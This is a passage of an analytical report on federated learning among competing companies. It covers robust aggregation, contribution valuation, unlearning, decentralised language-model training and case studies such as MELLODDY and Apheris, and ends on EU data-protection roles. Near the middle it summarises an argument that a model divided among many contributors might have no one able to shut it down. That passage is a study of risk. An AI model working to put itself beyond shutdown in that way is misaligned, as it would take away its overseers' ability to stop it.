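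Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a participant prove a statement about a secret number without revealing the number, partly solve this problem. In *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025), each participant proves that its hidden update is no larger than an agreed limit, and the server discards any update without a valid proof. If the limit in the example were 10, C could no longer send 500, but it could still send 10 instead of 5, which would raise the average from 3.67 to 5.33. The system needs three rounds of messages per sum, compared with 9 to 13 for the best earlier system with 1,000 participants, though each participant does about 1.6 times as much computing. It still uses a central server, and its privacy guarantee assumes that the operator follows the protocol.

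*SLVR* (2025) adds a test of how accurate each hidden update is on other participants' examples. Several computers run the test jointly on encrypted data. It can catch a harmful update of normal size, but it takes far more computation than a size check.

Lesaignoux and colleagues let the operator see the updates and focused on making it filter them honestly. Their aggregator compares each update's direction with that of the sum of all updates, excludes those whose similarity falls below a threshold, and proves that it applied this rule correctly. They avoided the median because sorting takes a lot of computation to prove. Proofs took minutes, and accuracy fell by less than 4% on average under attack. The proofs don't reveal which updates the aggregator rejected, so attackers can't learn to stay just above the threshold, but an honest vendor also wouldn't know if it had been excluded.

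Giskard, Touat and colleagues' own system, computes a hidden median without any server. It works by asking yes-or-no questions. With the honest values 2, 4 and 5, and a range from 0 to 8, the search goes like this:

1. How many values are at most 4? Two out of three, so the median is at most 4.
2. How many are at most 2? One, so the median is above 2.
3. How many are at most 3? One, so the median is between 3 and 4.

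Small committees add up the answers in encrypted form and reveal only the totals, with some noise added for differential privacy. A dishonest member gets one vote per question, so sending 500 has no more effect than sending 8. The system withstands dishonest members as long as they make up less than a quarter of the federation, so it needs at least five members to withstand one.

With 1,000 members, a tenth of them dishonest, one member may have to send and receive 392 gigabytes of data to find the median of a single parameter. A handful of vendors would exchange far less, but the amount of data also grows with the number of parameters, and even the small digit-recognising network from 2016 had 199,210.

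The median also fails when members' data differ greatly. Touat and colleagues tested it without encryption on handwritten digits, with 25 dishonest members out of 100. Under one attack, accuracy was 97% when everyone had similar data, but 18% when about half the members had mostly one digit. A more sophisticated rule kept 97% accuracy in the uneven case, but it requires too much computation to use on hidden updates.

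Three vendors may do better with a simpler arrangement. They could mask their updates, prove that each update is within bounds, and keep signed copies. If a total looked wrong, an auditor could examine the copies. The vendors would have to trust the auditor only in a dispute, but a carefully planted backdoor might never lead to a dispute.

### What is each contribution worth?

If vendors share the profits from a model, free-riding affects their income as well as the model's accuracy, so they need a way to value each vendor's contribution. In *Managing Federated Learning on Decentralized Infrastructures as a Reputation-based Collaborative Workflow*, Wang and Zhao (2025) propose blockchain contracts that reward and penalise participants according to their contribution and reputation. They note that earlier schemes leave it unclear whether rewards are too generous or too small to motivate anyone.

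A common measure is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It adds the vendors one at a time, records how much each improves the model, and averages the results over every possible order. Suppose the models beat guessing by these margins, in percentage points:

| Trained by | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 10 | 20 | 26 | 24 | 28 | 32 | 34 |

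A adds 10 points if it comes first but only 2 if it comes last. Averaged over all six orders, A's contribution is 5 points, B's is 12 and C's is 17. C would receive half the reward, although it has 60% of the records.

The calculation needs a score for every combination of vendors, which means seven scores for three vendors and 1,023 for ten. It also conflicts with privacy in the same way, because anyone who sees the combined update for A and B and the one for all three can subtract one from the other to find C's update. The vendors again have to agree on whose customers to use for the test.

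False identities can also distort the result. If C also joins through a subsidiary and enters the same data twice, the model doesn't improve, but C's combined Shapley value rises from 17 to about 19.7 points. Its share of the reward grows from 50% to 58%, which reduces A's and B's shares.

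## Who controls the model and the data once the server is gone?

The server's operator decides who takes part, how much each update counts and when training ends. If the vendors remove the server, who takes over these powers depends on the design. The table assumes that nobody masks their updates.

| Design | Reads single updates | Sets the weights | Admits or expels members | Can release the model | Can stop training |
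|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operator | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator and every member | Operator |
| Split aggregators | Each aggregator, in fragments | Each aggregator, for its fragment | Members, though an aggregator can ignore one | Every member | Any aggregator, until someone replaces it |
| Rotating aggregator | That round's aggregator | That round's aggregator | Whoever can change the membership list | Every member | Nobody alone |
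| Gossip averaging | Each member's neighbours | Each member, for its own model | Each member, for its own links | Every member | Nobody alone |
| Ledger | Whoever does the averaging | Author of the contract, or each member | A quorum of validators | Every member | Enough validators to block a quorum |

Removing the server hardly changes who can release the model, because every vendor already had a complete copy. An operator has exclusive control only over versions it does not share with the vendors.

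Under gossip averaging, one participant may not be able to expel another on its own. In the ring of four, if C cuts its link to D, D's updates still reach C through A and B until A also cuts its link to D.

The entries for stopping training change if the vendors mask their updates and cancel incomplete rounds, as a small federation should, because one absent vendor then halts training for everyone. The arrangement that best protects A's updates therefore also lets any one of its rivals stop the training. The remaining vendors can respond by forming a new group without the absent one.

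### What stays the same

A's customer records stay on A's machines with or without a server, so decentralising gives A no extra control over its raw data.

Somebody also still has to write the software, choose the model's architecture and decide who may join. *Cortex-FL* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a ledger-based system in which some members train the model and others vote on whether each new version is an improvement. A smart contract then selects the version for the next round. But the organiser defines the task, prepares the model code, sets the training parameters and fixes the list of members before training starts. The developers build the approved model code into the software, and the members exchange their models through Amazon's cloud storage. Each member can refuse to join or to run the code, but if it takes part, it mostly has to accept the organiser's terms.

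In the usual design that Lo and colleagues describe, the coordinator also stores the model after training and deploys it to users. Singh, Lu and colleagues, in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, want to decentralise this wider process as well as the training. They suggest that smart contracts could enforce routine rules, such as how long to keep data, while members vote on major changes to the model's architecture. They would also rely on a network of well-equipped "super-nodes" to police bad behaviour, and whoever ran them would have considerable power.

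### Copies, leaks and splits

An operator that runs the server could keep the final model to itself and answer members' queries for a fee. When members do the averaging themselves, each normally ends up with a full working copy that no one else can recall. If the vendors discover a serious fault in the model, each has to withdraw its own copy, and the others may have no way to check that it did.

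One leak is enough to expose the model. If each vendor had a 2% chance of a leak in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6% with three vendors, 18% with ten and 52% with 36. With an ordinary server, the vendors have copies anyway, so removing the server leaves one fewer copy to leak. With three vendors, that lowers the chance from about 8% to 6%, assuming the server was as likely to leak as a vendor.

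If vendors A, B and C train a model together, C can stop exchanging updates and continue with its own copy, which contains what the model has learned from A and B. With a server, members can treat the version it distributes as official. Without one, C's version and the one that A and B share have equal standing unless a contract settles who may sell the model or use its name.

Vendors that split up may find it hard to merge their versions of the model later, because they no longer do the frequent averaging that keeps models compatible. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one language model separately on mathematics, computer code and educational text, then averaged them. The averaged model scored 39.6 across 24 tasks, below the 42.5 of the mathematics model alone.

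### Leaving the federation

When D leaves the ring of four, the other vendors' models retain the effects of its training. Suppose D's last training step raised a parameter by 1. After one round of averaging, A, C and D each have a third of that change. After two rounds, every vendor has at least 22% of it. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* that these shares quickly approach $1/N$ in a network of $N$ members.

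The remaining vendors can't remove D's influence just by subtracting its old updates, because they calculated their own later updates from models that D had influenced. They could retrain from scratch without D, but that may take as much computation as the original training. Machine unlearning uses less computation by changing the existing model to resemble the one that retraining would have produced.

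*Federated Unlearning* (2022) describes an early method that uses a server. A departing participant reverses its training to make the model worse on that participant's data, while keeping it close to a model built from the others' contributions. The server and the remaining participants then repair the model with a few ordinary training rounds.

Wu and colleagues calculate a correction instead. If member $c$ leaves, the correction is

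$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N-1}\,\hat{H}^{-1}\,\nabla f_c(w)$$

where $w$ is the current model, $\nabla f_c$ is the gradient of the leaver's loss, and $\hat{H}$ measures how sharply the remaining members' average loss curves. Suppose again that the best parameter values for the four vendors are 0, 4, 8 and 12, and that their joint model has settled at 6. If D leaves, retraining would give the average of 0, 4 and 8, which is 4. If each vendor's loss is half the squared distance from its best value, D's gradient is 6 − 12 = −6 and the curvature is 1. The correction is −6/3, or −2, and takes the model from 6 to exactly 4.

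(The general procedure in the paper also divides each correction by the number of members. This makes sense when a member deletes only some of its records, but here it would leave the model at 5.5.)

The correction is only approximate for most real models, so the leaver adds random noise to hide the remaining difference. This gives a guarantee of the same form as differential privacy, limiting how easily anyone could tell the corrected models from retrained ones. But Wu and colleagues prove it only for convex losses, which have a single valley, and the losses of neural networks generally aren't convex.

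They tested the method with ten members. In the results below, the members formed a ring and each deleted a tenth of its records.

| Accuracy | Retrained, similar data | Unlearned, similar data | Retrained, different data | Unlearned, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 86.3% | 86.6% | 86.6% | 87.0% |
| Clothing | 84.2% | 84.4% | 82.4% | 81.1% |
| Small photographs | 59.0% | 55.3% | 51.7% | 45.1% |

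Unlearning took about 97% less time than retraining. Accuracy fell little or not at all on the two easier tasks, but it fell several points on the photographs, for which the researchers used a deep network. A membership attack on the deleted records did barely better than guessing. But the published tables don't include the attack's success rate before the deletion, so the attack may never have worked well on these models.

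The method also needs every vendor to cooperate, possibly just after they have fallen out. D has to collect curvature information from all the others, who may not want to send a departing rival anything calculated from their data. The others then have to apply the correction that D sends back. If D is bankrupt, it may not be able to calculate the correction, and if the others expelled it for cheating, it might send a harmful one.

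### How would the leaver know?

D stops receiving the model when it leaves, so it can't easily check that the others have applied the correction. Methods differ considerably in how much they remove. In tests by *FedCARE* (2026), a model was 78.52% accurate after a participant left, close to the 78.63% from retraining. Another method still scored 54.10% on material it was supposed to have removed.

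Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning*, compare four kinds of evidence that a leaver could ask for:

- Cryptographic proofs can show that someone ran the agreed procedure correctly, but they take a lot of computation for large models.
- Protected hardware can attest which program it loaded at much lower cost, but its memory is often too small for a large model.
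- A ledger can preserve a record of the steps, without proving that they removed the leaver's influence.
- Testing the new model on the leaver's records is cheap, but a dishonest party can invent the results.

Nguyen and colleagues assume that a service provider coordinates the unlearning. Without one, D would need separate evidence from A, B and C. Even a perfect proof from each vendor would show only that it had produced a corrected model, not that it had deleted the old one. The vendors may also have a legitimate reason to keep old versions, because Nguyen and colleagues want participants who leave to be able to change their minds, and restoring a contribution requires a saved copy. D therefore needs a contract that obliges the others to delete or lock away earlier models.

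### Keeping contributions separate

Unlearning is difficult because averaging mixes everyone's contributions into the same parameters. Shi and colleagues avoid this in FlexOlmo by giving each data owner a separate part of a language model. They use a mixture of experts, a design in which a router decides how much each of several modules contributes to processing a piece of text. It works like this:

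1. One organisation trains a model on public text and gives every data owner a copy.
2. Each owner adds a module and trains it on its own data, while leaving the public model unchanged.
3. The owner also trains a short list of numbers that tells the router which text suits its module.
4. Someone combines the modules and the lists into one model.

Owners can do this at different times and don't exchange updates. Because they all train alongside the same unchanged public module, their own modules work together fairly well afterwards. The output for an input $x$ is

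$$y = \sum_i \text{softmax}(r(x))_i \, M_i(x)$$

where $M_i$ is a module, $r(x)$ contains the router's scores, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose the public module scores 1, A's module 2 and B's module 0. Their weights are 24%, 67% and 9%. If A leaves, whoever runs the model deletes A's module and its list. The public module and B's module then have weights of 73% and 27%, without any retraining.

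The researchers first tested a version with a public module and three others, for mathematics, code and educational text.

| Model | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Best earlier method of merging separate models | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Mixture of experts trained on pooled data, same computation | 46.3 |
| Mixture of experts trained on pooled data, twice the computation | 51.5 |

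Keeping the data apart therefore reduced quality somewhat compared with the best pooled model, but not compared with a pooled model that used the same amount of computation. A larger version with eight modules raised the average score on 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4. The paper's headline gain of 41% is hard to reconcile with these averages, which imply 30% for the smaller version and 24% for the larger one. When the researchers removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks.

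Shi and colleagues also tried to extract training documents by giving the model the first few words and prompting it to continue. Out of 10,000 mathematical documents, they recovered 0.7% from FlexOlmo and 1.6% from a separate model trained on the mathematics data. A model not trained on the data still reproduced 0.1%, because some texts are predictable. They advise owners of sensitive data to train with differential privacy.

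The separation has one small gap. The model scores 47.8 after a final step that adjusts all the router's lists together, using public text that resembles each owner's data. If A leaves after this step, slight traces of its influence may remain in the other lists. Skipping the step lowers the score to 46.7.

For competing vendors, the larger problem is that A's module reflects only A's data. B and C can study it in isolation, much as they could study an unmasked update, and they can keep a copy after A withdraws. FlexOlmo makes a contribution easy to remove, but it doesn't force a dishonest partner to remove it. The experiments also used simulated data owners, so they provide little evidence of how rivals would behave.

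### Training language models over the internet

Some groups now train large language models on computers that belong to many people or companies. The contributors mainly share computing power, often for payment. The training text is usually public, so they have little reason to hide data from one another, but they still have to decide who controls the trained model.

Ordinary training methods exchange far too much data to work over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that simply sharing every update this way would take 5,000 years for a model with 671 billion parameters. Newer methods compress the updates and send them less often.

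Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used such methods in *Covenant-72B* to train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Anyone with at least eight high-end Nvidia chips could join, and every contributor held a full copy of the model. It scored 67.1% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that Meta trained in the normal way. An earlier internet-trained model, INTELLECT-1, had 10 billion parameters and scored 32.7%.

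Central control remained even though entry was open. A validator scored the updates and chose which ones counted in each round. The project coordinated its work and rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network. It left in April 2026 after a dispute over who controlled that network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports that Covenant AI's founder accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of asserting control over the project. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves denied forcing Covenant AI out and said he had no power to suspend its token payments. But Index.vn's *Covenant AI exits Bittensor over governance concerns, TAO falls 18percent* points out that Bittensor's own documents give the highest level of access to a "Triumvirate" of foundation employees, alongside a senate.

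Distributing the machines doesn't necessarily distribute control. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, with one company in charge throughout.

### Models that nobody holds whole

Other projects divide the model into consecutive stages, so each contributor needs to hold only one. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) explains that machines therefore don't each need enough memory for the entire model. Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports an early run of that system with 100 billion parameters split into 16 stages, at about 65% of the speed of a comparable data centre.

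Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a 40-day run in which 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, helped to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Each machine held one of the model's seven stages. Avraham and colleagues write that the run "was not decentralized". Pluralis, the company behind it, controlled admission, and only its machines averaged the parameters. Its machines also saved copies of the stages, so the company could presumably have assembled the full model.

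A contributor might also leave and rejoin repeatedly to collect all the stages. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by changing neighbouring stages together, so that stages collected at different times don't fit. Suppose one stage multiplies its input by 6 and the next by 0.5, for a combined factor of 3. The protocol can change these numbers to 12 and 0.25, and later to 60 and 0.05, while keeping the combined factor at 3. But someone who combines the old 12 with the new 0.05 gets 0.6.

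In tests on two small language models, 10,000 such changes had almost no effect on quality and added 1.6% to training time. Repairing a mismatched set of stages took at least 60% of the text needed to train from scratch, so a thief would still save up to 40% of that text.

Three vendors could divide a model this way to stop any of them from leaving with it. Each would then need the other two every time it used the model, and would have to send them its customers' records in processed form. The security argument also assumes that an attacker controls only a tiny fraction of the machines, which would not be true if the attacker were one of the three vendors.

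*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) argues that there may be no one able to shut down a model divided among thousands of contributors. A company can switch off its own data centre, but a shared model keeps running as long as enough contributors stay to hold all its parts. If the model earns them money, they have a reason to stay, and newcomers have a reason to replace anyone who leaves. Outsiders could try to ruin the training by joining and sending bad updates, but this is less likely to succeed the better the system checks its contributors' work. They might then have to disrupt the communication networks.

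Long, who works at Pluralis, considers this the most serious long-term risk of the approach. Long still expects shared training to reduce the overall danger from advanced AI, because outsiders could inspect the training methods and data, contributors would have to agree to changes, and companies would have less reason to race one another. That argument depends on contributors sharing control, which they did not do in the Pluralis run. Pluralis could probably have ended that run by switching off the machines that did the averaging. Covenant AI's model is harder to withdraw because the company has published it for anyone to download.

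## What have competing companies agreed to in practice?

Competing companies do train models together. In the best-documented cases, they used a central server and usually let an outside company run it. The largest early example is MELLODDY, in which ten drug companies trained joint models for three years, until 2022. Tech.eu's *EU-backed healthcare project rolls out platform for federated learning in drug discovery* lists the members as Amgen, Astellas, AstraZeneca, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, GSK, Servier, Janssen, Merck KGaA and Novartis. The European Union and the industry funded the project with €18 million.

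### What the ten companies shared

Drug companies run assays, laboratory experiments that measure, for example, how strongly a molecule acts on a protein. A model that predicts the results helps chemists decide which molecules to make. But as Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues explain in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022), no company would share its results with another, because they are trade secrets and mostly not yet protected by patents.

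The companies' combined data covered more than 2.6 billion measurements, 21 million molecules and 40,000 assays, according to *MELLODDY* (2022), the paper on the project's scientific findings. Only about 100 million of those measurements belonged to the main prediction tasks. Most of the rest came from quicker screening tests, which the companies used to train the models but not to score them.

The companies seldom ran the same assays, so one model with the same outputs for everyone would have been of little use. They divided it into a common trunk and private heads:

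$$h = \sigma(W_0 x), \qquad \hat{y}_n = W_n h$$

Here $x$ is a molecule's fingerprint, a list of its structural features. The trunk, $W_0$, combines these features into a summary, $h$, that is useful for predicting many assays ($\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function). Company $n$'s head, $W_n$, turns the summary into predictions for its own assays. The companies trained the trunk together and all received the same one, but each company trained its head alone and did not share it. They also removed the names and targets of the assays before loading their data, so the platform identified each assay only by a column number.

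A company therefore gained from its rivals' data but could not predict the results of their assays. This probably made the deal easier to accept than ordinary federated averaging, in which every member receives the whole model. The software also let companies share a head for standard tests that several of them buy from the same contract laboratories.

### Was MELLODDY decentralised?

MELLODDY's aggregation was central, although descriptions of the project often suggest otherwise. The American Statistical Association's conference session *Breaking Silos* (2026) presents MELLODDY as an application of federated learning, which it defines as "decentralized model training". Oldenhof and colleagues call the platform's administration decentralised, meaning that each company managed its own systems and data in its own Amazon Web Services (AWS) account.

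A training step went like this:

1. Each company calculated the trunk's gradient on a batch of its own data.
2. It masked the gradient and sent it to a central account.
3. Owkin, a French technology company, ran that account, which added up the ten gradients and returned the total.
4. Each company removed the remaining mask and updated its copy of the trunk.

Kubermatic, another technology partner, ran a second central account that handled software versions, security keys and cost reports.

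The ledger in MELLODDY's full name, *Machine Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug Discovery*, belongs to the orchestrator, the component that assigns tasks and checks permissions. The orchestrator also stores non-sensitive information about models and datasets so that members can verify that nobody has changed them. It can run on either a distributed ledger or a single central machine, and Oldenhof and colleagues do not specify which the ten companies used. In either case, the averaging took place in Owkin's account.

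### What Owkin could see and change

The project's researchers found that someone who saw one company's update could tell with more than 90% accuracy whether a given molecule was in that company's data. A rival could use this to find out which compounds the company was working on. The researchers rejected differential privacy because it made the models too inaccurate, and chose secure aggregation, with two changes to the standard protocol.

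They left out the procedure for recovering from dropouts, so all ten companies had to stay connected throughout.

They also added a secret that all the companies knew but Owkin did not. In the three-vendor example, the masked numbers were 6, 7 and −2. If each vendor adds a common secret of 100, the server receives 106, 107 and 98, which add up to 311. The vendors subtract 300 to get the true total, 11, but the operator can't read even the total. This should also make it harder for an operator to send out a cleverly altered model, because it does not know the original model.

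Members could still test the combined update for a molecule and learn that some company had it, though not which one. If one company left, the others could compare the combined updates from before and after it left. The researchers suggest a contract that lets companies join or leave only in groups.

They were less worried about sabotage, reasoning that a company that cheats also needs a good model. This argument is weak, because Dorner and colleagues found that a competitor can spoil its rivals' result without spoiling its own. MELLODDY's better protection was that the companies had all checked the code each of them ran.

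An outside firm, Cirosec, audited the whole platform. Security experts at each of the ten drug companies then reviewed the findings and the code, and all ten signed off. After that, at least three of the companies had to review any code change before it went into use, so Owkin ran the server but could not decide alone how it behaved.

The companies chose the aggregation weights by experiment. By default, every data point counted equally, so companies with more data had more influence. The companies also tried weights that made their influence more equal, but the default worked better.

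### What they gained and what it cost

All ten companies reported benefits, though the average gains were modest. Federated models were typically 4% better than a company's own at sorting molecules into active and inactive, and 2% better at predicting the strength of an effect. These percentages appear to be shares of the gap between the company's own score and a perfect score of 1. If so, a 4% gain would raise a score of 0.60 to about 0.616. The range of molecules for which the models gave confident predictions grew by 10%.

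Gains were larger for assays of toxicity and of how the body absorbs and processes a drug. More data continued to help, with diminishing returns. The published results don't include financial figures for any of this, so they cannot show whether the gains were worth the expense.

Computing cost $1.189 million in the third year, or about $119,000 for each of the ten companies if they shared it equally. One training run, with about 20 passes through the data, took between a day and a half and eleven days. The security rules also slowed the work. Only a company's own staff could enter its systems, so the platform's engineers had to help them fix faults without seeing the machines. A mistake at one company could mean extra work for the other nine.

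Reaching the agreement was hard too. A blogger who took part in the earliest discussions calls the project's start a "painful process" in *Paper comment* (2023). The blogger admires the result and was once supervised by Hugo Ceulemans, who led the project at Janssen.

When the funding ended, the partners published much of the code and said they would extend the technology to other fields. Oldenhof and colleagues mention talks about further use of the platform, but neither they nor Tech.eu reports that the ten companies agreed to continue. Several of the companies have since joined other federations. AWS lists Amgen, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, Janssen's parent company, as members of the FAITE Consortium, which uses a platform from Rhino Federated Computing.

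### Protein models run by Apheris

Johnson & Johnson also belongs to a network of nine drug companies run by Apheris, which sells federated-learning software. The network's first project improved OpenFold3, an open-source model that predicts how a protein and a small molecule fit together. University researchers built OpenFold3 as a reproduction of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3. Drug companies have helped pay for such open models to avoid depending on Google, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. This is some of the clearest evidence that companies worry about a dominant supplier, though their concern here was with a supplier of models rather than a server operator.

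Apheris describes itself as "neutral by design" in *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. It provides the software and also handles the planning, contracts, approvals and scientific discussions between members. Two of its staff, Dobson and Roehm, write in *Federated data collaboration in BioPharma* that federation "cannot solve the issue of trust" on its own. They were presenting a product meant to fill that gap, but MELLODDY's experience supports their claim.

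AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda took part in the first project. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes a training run of nearly a month, coordinated by a central orchestrator, in which each company used 16 high-end Nvidia chips. After every ten training steps, each company sent an update of about 2 gigabytes, and the orchestrator waited for all five updates before starting the next round. If one company takes 24 seconds longer than the others in each round, everyone loses 40 minutes over 100 rounds, and if one company's system fails, training stops for all five. Apheris accepted this so that faster companies would not have more influence on the model.

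The companies' firewalls allowed only outgoing connections. This hinders decentralised training, because two companies that both block incoming connections cannot send models to each other directly. They would need a relay outside both firewalls, which somebody would have to run. In a full mesh, each company would also have to upload its update four times instead of once, for a total of 8 gigabytes instead of 2, over connections that Apheris says were already very limited.

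The results look better than MELLODDY's. The companies trained the model on 20,167 private structures and tested it on 1,056 others. According to Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data*, the share of small molecules that the model placed correctly rose from 28.9% to 46.8%, and the share of high-quality predictions of the contact area between molecule and protein rose from 35.6% to 52.1%. The network's page lists the model's lead over the best public model in placement as 10 points in one passage and 11 in another.

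These comparisons favour the federated model, because the test structures came from the same five companies and the public models had never trained on such data. A company deciding whether to join would learn more from a comparison with a model trained only on its own data. Apheris reports that the federated model beat all five of these single-company models, but gives no margin in its summary. An average over all the companies' structures also doesn't show whether each company got better results on its own structures.

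Apheris calls its aggregation privacy-preserving but doesn't explain whether the orchestrator could see individual updates. It does test finished models by attacking them to check whether they leak private data.

The participating companies own the trained model and have not shared it outside the group. Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold*, which reprints part of a *Nature* report, says there were no plans to do so.

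Apheris advertises that the project took less than ten weeks, measured from the first training run on one of its web pages and from the signing of the contract on another. Either would be quick, although the companies must have spent time negotiating before they signed. AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson are now training a second model, which predicts how tightly a molecule binds to a protein. Three of the four took part in the first project, so they presumably thought it worthwhile.

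### Eli Lilly's TuneLab

In TuneLab, one competitor supplies the models and the others help to improve them. Eli Lilly launched it in September 2025 and gave selected biotechnology companies free access to models trained on its own research data. That data had cost more than $1 billion to produce (Buntz, *Lilly launches TuneLab, sharing AI drug-discovery models with biotechs*, 2025). The first partners included Circle Pharma and insitro. According to BioPharma Dive, a company must have a drug candidate in preclinical development to qualify.

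In exchange, the partners train the models on their own data. Goodwin's *Forces of Law 2026* (2026) treats this as a standard type of AI agreement in the industry. Drug Discovery News' *Eli Lilly's new AI platform could boost biotechs' productivity with a catch* notes that each partner's updates also improve Lilly's own models.

Published accounts differ on who runs the server. Drug Discovery News writes that Lilly combines the updates and sends out the improved model. But Tamarind Bio, another of Lilly's technology partners, says that Rhino provides and operates the federated system. Most likely, Rhino runs the machines on Lilly's instructions. Carahsoft's *Reduce the time to cross-site data collaborations with Rhino Health* describes Rhino's platform as centrally orchestrated, with a cloud service connecting programs that run behind each participant's firewall.

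If so, Rhino's presence gives the partners only limited protection, because Lilly still chooses the partners and the models. A small company that came to rely on TuneLab would have little say if Lilly changed the terms.

TuneLab resembles the unequal trades between large and small firms in Tsoy and Konstantinov's model. Lilly lets its partners use its models but keeps its raw data private. The partners seem to find this worthwhile, since they could not build comparable models themselves. None of these accounts reports how much the partners' data has improved the models, so the trade's value to either side is less clear than its terms.

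### Swift and the banks

Banks already jointly own a neutral organisation, Swift, a cooperative that carries financial messages between more than 11,500 institutions. In September 2025, Swift (2025) announced the results of fraud-detection experiments with 13 of them, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo.

The design uses a central server with secure aggregation. PYMNTS's *Google Cloud and Swift Partner on AI Model Training* reports that Rhino would build the platform and Capgemini, a consulting company, would install it. Swift led the project, but its announcement does not specify who would own a finished model.

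The shared model was twice as good at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. However, the ten million transactions were artificial, and the result also depends on how the designers spread the types of fraud across the banks. Swift planned to recruit more banks and then test with real transactions. Its announcement does not describe a system in regular use.

Banks can sometimes cooperate without federated learning. Five banks in Singapore have begun pooling transaction data to identify scams, according to PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026). If the banks are sharing the actual records, they are trusting whoever holds them far more than federated learning would require.

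### Hospitals made the same choice

Hospitals in a research project compete much less than drug companies, but they have also used a central server. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. The sites sent their updates to one aggregation server. The final model outlined the part of the tumour that surgeons can target 33% better than a model trained on public data, and the whole tumour 23% better.

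The hospitals and the drug companies both used a server, and the main difference between them was who received the trained model. The hospitals all wanted to outline the same kind of tumour, so they did not need private heads, and the researchers released the model for others to use. The drug companies kept their models among the members, and in some cases also kept the most valuable parts from one another.

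### Neutral, dominant or none

| Federation | Who runs the server | Who has the result | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELLODDY | Owkin | Each company has the trunk and its own head | 2% to 4% better predictions than alone |
| Apheris network | Apheris | The participating companies | Correct placements up from 28.9% to 46.8% |
| TuneLab | Rhino, for Lilly | Lilly, with access for partners | No figure reported |
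| Swift trials | Swift and its technology partners | Not stated | Twice as good at finding known frauds, on artificial data |
| Tumour study | The research team | Anyone | 23% to 33% better than a model trained on public data |

Companies of similar standing chose an operator that was not one of them. TuneLab is the only case in which a competitor clearly controls the terms, and the other companies there are much smaller and get something they could not easily make themselves. This fits what Barbereau and colleagues suggest, that whoever starts a collaboration usually controls it.

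Most of the cost of neutrality came from negotiation, audits and coordination. The companies also came to depend on a few suppliers. TuneLab and FAITE both use Rhino's platform, and Swift chose it for its trials. TuneLab and Apheris both build on Nvidia's open-source software, NVIDIA FLARE. During preparations for the OpenFold3 project, Apheris found a fault in a FLARE component that used up the orchestrator's memory and could have stopped the training. Apheris fixed the fault and shared the fix with all FLARE users.

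All of these federations use a coordinator, and the research on serverless training discussed earlier includes no example of competitors running a production system without one. Most of that research used simulated participants. Companies could be running such a system without announcing it, but there is no documented example. Oldenhof and colleagues observed in 2022 that even ordinary federated learning was far more common in academic papers than in real use, so the known cases are a small sample. These cases also exclude any company that refused to join because it distrusted the operator.

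For the companies that did join, the operator was rarely the hardest part to replace. Ten companies could have added up masked gradients themselves, but they would still have needed someone to write and maintain the software, help each company's engineers through its security systems, and keep everyone to the same timetable.

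## Who is responsible in law when there is no operator?

Vendors that remove the server usually take on its operator's legal duties themselves. EU law mostly places duties on those who sell products, make agreements with competitors or decide how personal data is used, and vendors still do all of these things without an operator. How they share the duties is often less clear.

Suppose vendors A, B and C make heart monitors that patients wear at home. They use gossip averaging in a full mesh to train a model that detects dangerous heart rhythms, and each sells the trained model in its own monitor. Legislation and court judgments bind them. Regulators' guidelines show how an authority will probably apply the law, but a court can disagree. Lawyers' commentary has no official force. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), does not appear to have ruled on federated learning, so the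 vendors have to reason from cases on other subjects.

### Controllers, joint controllers and processors

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a controller decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. Companies that make these decisions together are joint controllers.

With a central server, the roles are fairly easy to assign. A neutral host that only follows the vendors' instructions is a processor, and the vendors are controllers. If C runs the server and uses A's updates for its own purposes, C is also a controller, whatever the contract calls it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national regulators agree on a common reading of the law, wants the roles to depend on the facts. Its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026)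 include how the members govern the system and how they relate to one another among the relevant factors, and state that a decentralised design does not excuse breaking the law.

In the mesh, each vendor is the controller of its own patients' records. A, B and C also chose the model, its purpose and the training settings together, so they are probably joint controllers of the exchange and the averaging. If so, the GDPR has three main consequences:

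- They must agree who handles which duties, and make the main points available to patients.
- A patient can exercise data rights, such as access or erasure, against any of them.
- If unlawful processing harms a patient, each vendor responsible for any part of the harm owes the full compensation. It can then recover the others' shares from them.

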